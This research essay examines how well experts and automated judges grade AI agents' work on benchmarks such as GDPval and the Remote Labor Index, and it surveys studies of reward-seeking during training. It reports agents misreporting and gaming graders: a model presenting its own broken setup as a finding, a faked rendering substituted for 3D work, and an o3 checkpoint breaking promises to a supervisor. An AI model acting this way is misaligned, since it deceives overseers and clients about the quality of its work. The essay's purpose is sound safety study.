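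The graders could sometimes guess the author. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues left these clues in because removing them would have meant editing the work.

Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader trained by OpenAI agreed with experts 66% of the time. Suppose one deliverable in each pair really is better and graders make their mistakes independently. An expert would then pick the better one about 82% of the time and the automated grader about 75%. On these assumptions, experts are a fairly noisy gold score, and the automated grader is not much less accurate. But the 66% figure comes from ordinary model outputs, and agreement would probably be lower on the work of a policy trained against the grader. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend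 human experts and do not consider the automated grader a full substitute.

### Freelance projects and the paying client

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, use the stricter standard of whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The researchers, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, bought past projects from freelancers and kept 240, in fields including architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours.

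A human evaluator grades each project by reading the brief, comparing the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's, and deciding whether the agent's is at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which deliverable is the freelancer's, so they could mark work down just because an agent produced it.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried writing a rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to a single overall verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same weakness in medical rubrics, so it doesn't seem to be limited to medicine.

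Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, using majority votes of three. Agreement this high could arise by chance, because nearly all the early work failed. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

The best agent's automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the top score that month at 16.1%. The two figures may describe the same result, since 38 of all 240 projects is 15.8% and 37 of the 230 private projects is 16.1%. With 240 projects, a rate near 16% is uncertain by about 4.6 percentage points either way. The rise since 2025 is therefore much larger than chance would explain, but GPT-5.5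 and Opus 4.8 could be equally good.

Part of the rise came from changes other than better training. The 2025 agents had a budget of $30 per project. In July 2026, most had $50 and Fable 5 had $150, along with up to 24 hours and better tools for operating desktop software. A second agent also criticized each deliverable, and the first kept revising until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this loop improved results. This gives the optimists some support, because a model's criticism led to work that people liked better. However, the agent only had to get the critic's approval on one project, whereas a policy in training can spend hundreds of steps learning to exploit the critic's errors.

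### A judge calibrated on older models

The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with a frontier agent, which opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers set its passing threshold so that, on four earlier models, it accepted about as many projects as people did. They then applied it to two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
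|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted every project that people accepted, at least 65% of its passes for GPT-5.5 and 56% of those for Opus 4.8 were for projects people rejected. A policy trained on these verdicts would get most of its reward for unacceptable work.

This is probably not grader exploitation in the strict sense, because there is no sign that either model trained against this judge. A simpler explanation is that the older models' failures were obvious, while the newer models' are near misses, which are harder to detect. That is still a problem for optimists, because a judge that was accurate enough for one generation of models became much too lenient with the next before anyone had optimized against it.

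The reason seems to be that grading this work takes the same skills as doing it. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, and current agents are weak at operating 3D software. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it is useful for following progress from one model to the next. But GRPO needs a correct ranking of several attempts at the same project by the same model, which is harder.

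### An employer's standard and a maintainer's

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of the six models got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

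The leading models met 65% of the rubric items in the October 2026 round. Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The models may also have met mostly the easier items. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A judge who read only the write-up could easily have given it credit for the finding.

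Newer models still do not meet the employee standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall capabilities index, and none met it. Models have made progress, though. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Dropping such tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also means the average score understates how much models have improved.

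In software, we can compare experts' verdicts directly with those of automated tests. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real problem from an open-source project and runs tests on the agent's fix. METR (2026) measured the grading failure that Reed points to and found that maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the fixes that passed. According to the news site The Decoder, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 fixes. LeadDev reports that METR also mixed human-written patches into the review as a baseline. The baseline matters because maintainers are inconsistent. If they accepted only 70% of the human patches that deserved merging, an agent with a 35% acceptance rate would be doing half as well as people, rather than about a third as well.

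According to a summary on daily.dev, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 points below the automated score. The maintainers rejected fixes for poor code quality, for breaking unrelated code and sometimes for not solving the problem. The study also found that agents may be improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. We would expect this if training were raising test scores faster than quality, but the finding is one of the study's weaker results.

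METR warns against treating the rejections as a fundamental limit, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025. But in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), drawing on experience with the open-source project Apache DataFusion, still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom instead of the cause. Much of it probably came from people who typed a short prompt and barely looked at the result, so it may not represent what the best models can do when used carefully.

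### Mathematics near its ceiling

Scores in mathematics are much higher. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to the newsletter Latent Space, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives 98%. In Epoch AI's October test, the same model was roughly tied for the lead but still could not reliably meet the standard for staff work. Its size and general pretraining therefore can't explain why it does so much better at mathematics.

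Verifiers may well explain part of the difference between the scores, as Kyars's rule about verifiability would predict, but the scores also measure different things. A FrontierMath problem has one answer, which a model can find without using design software, while a staff task has many requirements and one serious mistake can make the result unusable.

Fields with partial verifiers also weaken the simple version of this argument, because programs that can check some of the work are evidently not enough to produce high scores. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1 at 167, though tests can check much of both subjects. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, a benchmark from November 2026, includes chip design, quantitative trading and software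 engineering, where programs can also check much of the work. The best model at launch scored only 12.0 overall. GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by late November, but in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it bad at software engineering.

### What the scores imply about judged rewards

Low scores on real work could come from a lack of skill, tools or training data, as people who make the third forecast expect, so such scores don't show that graders are the bottleneck. In the Remote Labor Index's first round, Scale AI found poor quality in 45.6% of the failures, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Some projects failed for more than one reason. A better judge might have helped with the poor-quality work. But a simple program could catch a truncated video or an empty file, so better judges were probably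 not the agents' greatest need in those cases.

Some of the shortfall disappears without any training. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and look at its files as images, its win rate with human graders rose by five points. The share of attempts in which it inspected its own deliverables rose from 15% to 97%. The model could already do these checks, and a paragraph of instructions got it to do them more often, as a better reward might also have done.

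Project length doesn't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index either, since agents did about as well on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. This is mild evidence that long assignments aren't uniquely difficult for agents, though it doesn't show how well judges can grade them.

Rising scores are just as hard to interpret. They show that exploitation has not cancelled the gains from training, but not how much it has reduced them. Suppose training with an ideal grader would have raised an automation rate from 8% to 25%, and exploitation took away nine points of that gain. The published rate would still double to 16%.

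If developers stop training before quality falls, the public never sees the decline. Expert scores could therefore rise with each release even if developers had to end every training run early because its judge was no longer useful.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that a model could do the whole job. Models tested on GDPval did worse when given less context, and figuring out what the client wants is often a large part of an assignment.

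### Grading several checkpoints of one run

The missing experiment would track experts' grades and the training judge's scores through a single run:

1. Train a policy on open-ended tasks with a fixed judge, saving a copy (a checkpoint) at regular intervals.
2. Have each checkpoint do the same set of tasks, which the developer keeps out of training.
3. Score every deliverable with the training judge.
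4. Have experts compare the same deliverables with a professional's work, without knowing which checkpoint produced them or in what order.

If the win rate in expert grading kept rising along with the judge's scores, the judge would not yet be limiting that run. If the win rate fell while the judge's scores rose, the experts would have confirmed overoptimization on real work. If it stayed flat, the developer would need to repeat the run with a better judge to find out why.

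No developer seems to have published such a test. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the proxy reward and gold score throughout training runs, but models produced the gold score, and the human experts checked the judges on answers from older models. Meta's 38 human comparisons involved only the model before and after training. The Center for AI Safety compared human and judge evaluations of the same projects, but across different companies' models, which differ in much more than training length.

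### What the grades would cost

GDPval's 220 graded tasks are too few if each gets one comparison. A win rate near 50% would be uncertain by 6.6 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 220) ≈ 0.066

The difference between two checkpoints would be uncertain by 9.3 points. If quality really fell by five points between them, an experiment of this size would detect the drop less than one time in five.

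To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the developer would need this many comparisons for each checkpoint:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The formula assumes that win rates are near 50%, that ties count as half a win or don't occur, and that comparisons are independent. At one hour per comparison and an assumed $100 an hour, grading each checkpoint would cost $157,000. Grading five would cost $785,000, about the compute cost of training on 330 tasks at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 each. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but most university groups could not.

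Experts would need fewer comparisons if they compared the two checkpoints' deliverables directly instead of comparing each with a professional's. If we can place all three on a single scale of quality, a checkpoint that wins 45% of comparisons against the professional should also win about 45% against a checkpoint that wins 50% against the professional. Detecting this difference takes 785 comparisons in total, because the experts measure one win rate instead of the difference between two.

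| Design for two checkpoints | Comparisons | Cost at $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Each against a professional's work | 3,140 | $314,000 |
| Each against the other | 785 | $78,500 |
| Each against a professional's work, allowing for expert error | about 7,480 | $748,000 |
| Each against the other, allowing for expert error | about 1,870 | $187,000 |

The last two rows use the earlier estimate that an expert picks the better deliverable 82% of the time. Because experts err in both directions, a real five-point fall appears as a fall of about 3.2 points in their verdicts, so detecting it takes 2.4 times as many comparisons.

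The Remote Labor Index uses direct comparisons between agents alongside its automation rate. These comparisons would be especially useful for following a single training run, because the automation rate reliably detects only large changes. With 240 projects, an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a decline only if the rate fell by about half, from 16% to 8%. Direct comparisons show only which checkpoint is better, though, and both could be far below a professional's standard.

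Grading 220 tasks seven times each would give about 1,540 comparisons, but these would not be independent, and the result might not hold for other tasks. It would be better to grade more tasks once each, and GDPval's full set has 1,320. Using the same tasks at both checkpoints reduces the number needed, because a very hard task lowers both win rates. If the two checkpoints' results on the same task had a correlation of 0.3, about 1,100 tasks would be enough instead of 1,570.

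The judge's scores can't replace many of the human grades. If a judge agrees with experts 66% of the time, and each side of a comparison wins about equally often, its verdicts explain only about a tenth of the variation in the experts' verdicts. Using the judge to sharpen the estimate would save roughly a tenth of the expert comparisons. Automated signals are probably more useful for choosing which checkpoints to grade. A developer could use the self-internalization gap to guess where quality peaked, then pay experts to compare that checkpoint with the final one.

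The policy also has to be good enough for the comparisons to be informative. Most of the published training experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If such a model lost nearly every comparison with a professional at every checkpoint, we would learn very little from 1,570 grades. The companies with suitable models have the least reason to publish a curve showing where their training stops working.

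Qualified graders may be harder to find than the money to pay them, because the experts who could grade a training run have a growing amount of other AI-generated work to review. On DataFusion, the number of open pull requests, or proposed code changes, rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in less than three hours. Lamb says that creating a pull request now takes much less effort than reviewing it.

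### How the check wears out

Expert grades are a good gold score only while training is independent of them. Training on the test tasks is the most obvious way to make the grades unreliable. OpenAI has published the prompts and reference files for GDPval's 220 graded tasks, so later models may have been trained on them. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private for this reason.

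Keeping the tasks secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers can train on imitations. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching high-school students specifically for the SAT. If a developer buys thousands of tasks modeled on GDPval, the model may get much better at self-contained office assignments with tidy reference files but only a little better at office work in general. Experts would correctly judge that the deliverables had improved, but their grades wouldn't show that other work had improved as much.

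A leaked rubric causes a different problem, because once a policy trains on the criteria, a high score no longer implies that the rest of the answer is good, as happened with the medical policies. This affects experts' overall verdicts less than their rubric scores, which is another advantage of the Remote Labor Index's method. OpenAI's automated grader has a similar weakness because anyone can use it. A developer who trained a model against it, or repeatedly adjusted one to get better grades from it, could no longer rely on its 66% agreement with experts.

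A developer can overuse the grades without training on them, by using the same grades to choose which checkpoint to release and to report its win rate. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and experts make 220 comparisons for each. The one with the highest win rate will look about five points better than it is, by luck, so the published win rate will be inflated. Grading the chosen checkpoint again on new tasks would correct this.

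The developer will also want to use the experts' verdicts to improve the judge, and often should. When experts reject work that the judge accepted, they have found an error that retraining should target. But a judge trained on those verdicts will agree with them more closely, so that agreement no longer shows how well it grades other work. One answer is to decide in advance which tasks will be used to retrain the judge and which will be used only to measure it. This raises the cost, because only the tasks kept for measurement count toward the 1,570.

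Grading a project once could cost a developer more than buying it. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each existing project and kept 240 of about 550, or roughly $94 per usable project before the cost of reviewing and cleaning them, while each comparison takes an hour or more of expert time. A developer can therefore afford to replace the tasks regularly, but experts must also grade the old checkpoints on each new set. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether the policy got worse or the tasks got harder.

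METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. As models master the tasks that are easy to grade, more of the evidence has to come from new tests using work that takes an expert an hour or more to judge.

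## Whether varied training teaches models to aim at the grader

In most published training experiments, one policy trains against one judge and has to discover that judge's errors from scratch. Frontier models train on many kinds of task with many graders. If those tasks have little in common except that each has a grader, working out what the grader rewards is the one strategy that earns a higher reward on all of them. A policy that learned this strategy could apply it to every new judge, and exploitation would get worse as training became broader, even if training runs didn't get longer.

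Researchers call the strategy of aiming at the grader "reward-seeking." Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means scoring well through actions the designers didn't intend. A well-known boat-racing program hacked its reward by spinning in circles for points, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model might consider faking its test results, then solve the problem properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the fake. This would be reward-seeking without reward hacking, because the model did what its developers wanted.

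### Practice that carries over

*Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model of how reward-seeking emerges, divides attempts into two kinds. In one kind, the model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that. In the other, it just uses a skill suited to the task. The toy model assumes that:

1. Whichever kind of attempt scores better becomes more common.
2. Each kind improves with use, and either could eventually reach a perfect score.
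3. Some of what the model learns on one task carries over to others.

Training on a single task favors reward-seeking only if reward-seeking scores higher at the start or improves faster than other strategies. With many tasks, the strategy that carries over best from one task to another has an advantage.

A simplified example shows why this matters when compute is fixed. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 attempts, divided equally among N kinds of task, and that a share c of the practice on each kind carries over to every other kind:

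effective practice per task = (10,000 ÷ N) × (1 + (N − 1) × c)

The values of c here are invented, 0.5 for reward-seeking and 0.01 for task-specific skill:

| Kinds of task | Reward-seeking | Task-specific skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5,500 | 1,090 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 199 |

Spreading the attempts over 100 kinds of task costs reward-seeking about half its practice and task-specific skill 98%.

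In *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training tasks could make reward-seeking dominate even when it started out very rare. Each tenfold drop in its starting rate multiplied the number of tasks required by about the same factor. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives a scoring advantage on average and carries over at least as well as direct skill.

One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over well to new tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The same is true of checking work before stopping, the habit that seemed to explain why training on some coding tasks improved scores on others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as only one of several motives that might spread because they apply to many tasks.

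The objection matters because doing what the user asked also earns reward on every task if the graders are sound. Reward-seeking scores higher mainly where a grader is wrong. Variety alone is therefore probably not enough to teach models to aim at the grader, and a fair number of the graders must also be flawed. Developers moving into open-ended work are likely to have plenty of flawed graders. They also can't easily stop reward-seeking from carrying over to other tasks, since they rely on the same carry-over to spread useful skills from checkable tasks to everything else.

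### How a trait spreads during training

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, treats the question more formally. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several models and training setups. Such measurements could test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

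*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related piece of mathematics, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that each attempt either has or lacks, the equation reduces to:

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (growth with the trait − growth without it)

Here p is the share of attempts with the trait, and growth is the factor by which one training update multiplies the probability of attempts of that kind. If the two growth factors differ by 0.1, a trait found in half of all attempts gains 2.5 percentage points in one update. A trait in one attempt in 1,000 gains about 0.01 points, and a trait that never appears can't spread.

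In one of the paper's experiments, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. The researchers made a trait more common among good actions, and it spread even though it earned no reward itself. The equation closely tracked its rise over repeated GRPO updates. Reasoning about the grader could spread in the same way, without raising scores, if the most careful attempts happened to include it.

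The equation holds for any run once the growth factors are known, but developers can't use it to predict which traits will grow fastest. To predict the effect of varied training, researchers also have to assume something about how well reward-seeking carries over between tasks, and that carryover is what most needs measuring.

### The grader gap in o3

Measuring reward-seeking is difficult because a model that wants a high grade and one that wants to do the job behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this by changing what the model had learned about its grader:

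1. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and textbooks in which OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and another party prefers the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of the model on those documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used double quotation marks.

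The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the difference the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

The documents need to describe a second party's preferences because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A change of style could then have been an attempt to please users. The documents also never describe how an AI model responds to these preferences, because the copies could have imitated that description.

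Højmark and colleagues measured four checkpoints from a capability-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap rose from the early to the late checkpoints whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other and left out the grader. The rise was clearest on short programming problems, and smaller and less certain on a set of agentic coding exercises, which are closer to the long assignments where graders are weakest.

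They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can complete the task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Grader gap | 16 points | 78 points |

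The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before learning from any documents as in the 87% condition. So the documents about task completion changed little, and most of the late gap came from how strongly the checkpoint responded to the idea that the grader rewards honesty. The gap also widened on a second test, which tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports.

### Whether the gap reveals a motive

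Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to get something else, so they are not claiming that the late checkpoint wanted a high grade. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, urges researchers to distinguish a model's actions from its motivations and to be humble about how well they can predict training's effect on those motivations.

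The rise might instead occur because later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or because they reason for longer and so are more likely to recall them. Højmark and colleagues tested these and several other explanations, and found that none adequately accounted for the result. The small changes in the other gaps are also good evidence against better recall, which should have widened those gaps too. But the researchers can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the documents about graders and the others.

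The method also made a mistake when Højmark and colleagues tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming problems, it identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, it rated the version trained to please users as slightly favoring the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model already favored the grader. Even if the method is biased toward graders, a constant bias wouldn't explain a gap that grows during training.

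A bigger problem is that the result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers. The replication was a small course project, and Olmo 3 may have had much less reinforcement learning than o3, or a narrower range of tasks. Still, it is the more independent of the two tests, because anyone can inspect the checkpoints.

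The models' written reasoning about graders gives mixed evidence. OpenAI found that reasoning about the scenario itself, instead of the task, increased during capability training in o3 and newer models across diverse environments. But on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues examined reasoned openly about the grader at almost the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. In an example the researchers chose because it was striking, one checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, noticed stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

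The o3 result doesn't confirm the hypothesis about variety either. Højmark and colleagues compared points in a single run, so they measured the effect of the amount of reinforcement learning, not its variety. In addition, the graders in their documents scored code, and a policy might respond differently to a judge of essays or market analyses.

### Faster exploitation and better work

Pessimists worry that if varied training does produce reward-seeking, the policy would find a new judge's errors sooner. GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after an attempt contains it. If one attempt in 10,000 contains an exploit by accident, a group of 16 attempts has about a 0.16% chance of including it. If the policy instead predicts what the judge is likely to reward, and so produces the exploit in one attempt in 50, the chance is about 28%. The proxy–gold gap would then open much earlier in the run.

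If varied training teaches models to aim at the grader, stronger policies could also find more of the grader's errors. Experiments that varied only the size of small policies didn't support that claim, but they wouldn't have detected an ability that comes from long, varied training. Agents have already learned a hidden judge's preferences from a few hundred scores when they tried to. Narrower tricks may carry over as well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that some learned shortcuts spread through further training, and that a model's normal score can hold steady or improve while a shortcut becomes more common.

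Optimists can point to the same table of broken promises. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late checkpoint, which was more reward-seeking, broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early one. If a developer repaired a rubric, the policy might therefore improve within a few steps, because it would quickly infer what the new criteria required.

How much this helps depends on the task. When transferring a company's accounts, a policy that aims for the highest grade has to move the invoices correctly, because a program checks them. But it would get a higher grade by guessing on the unclear payments, which only the judge grades. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares increasingly sophisticated attempts to make work look good to building a Potemkin village.

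If models seek reward, a poor grader would therefore become the bottleneck sooner, and replacing it would help more. Reward-seeking would also make expert grades harder to use as a check, because a policy that recognized a test might work more carefully on it than on a client's ordinary request. Developers would need test tasks that look like ordinary requests.

### Separating the two effects

*Physics of RL* proposes starting with small models. Researchers would first train a model to reason about its grader some of the time, then train it further on one environment or on several. If the theory is right, training on more environments should let reward-seeking take over even when it starts at a lower rate.

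A larger experiment could test what happens when these policies meet a new judge:

1. Train copies of one model on 5, 50 and 500 kinds of checkable task, with the same total compute.
2. Measure each copy's grader gap.
3. Train each copy on new open-ended tasks against a judge with a planted bias, and separately against the same judge without it.
4. Record when exploitation begins and how fast the gold score rises.

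If variety causes reward-seeking, the grader gap should be largest in the copy trained on 500 kinds of task. If reward-seeking then speeds up exploitation, that copy should also find the planted bias first. With the bias removed, its gold score should rise at least as fast as the others'.

Broad training would probably make that copy more capable in general, which could produce the same pattern. The researchers would therefore also need to compare two copies of the narrowly trained model. They would train one to please graders and the other to please users, as Højmark and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b, and check that both still had the same skills. If the grader-pleasing copy found the planted bias no sooner than the other, a large grader gap would be little help in predicting how long a judge will last in training.
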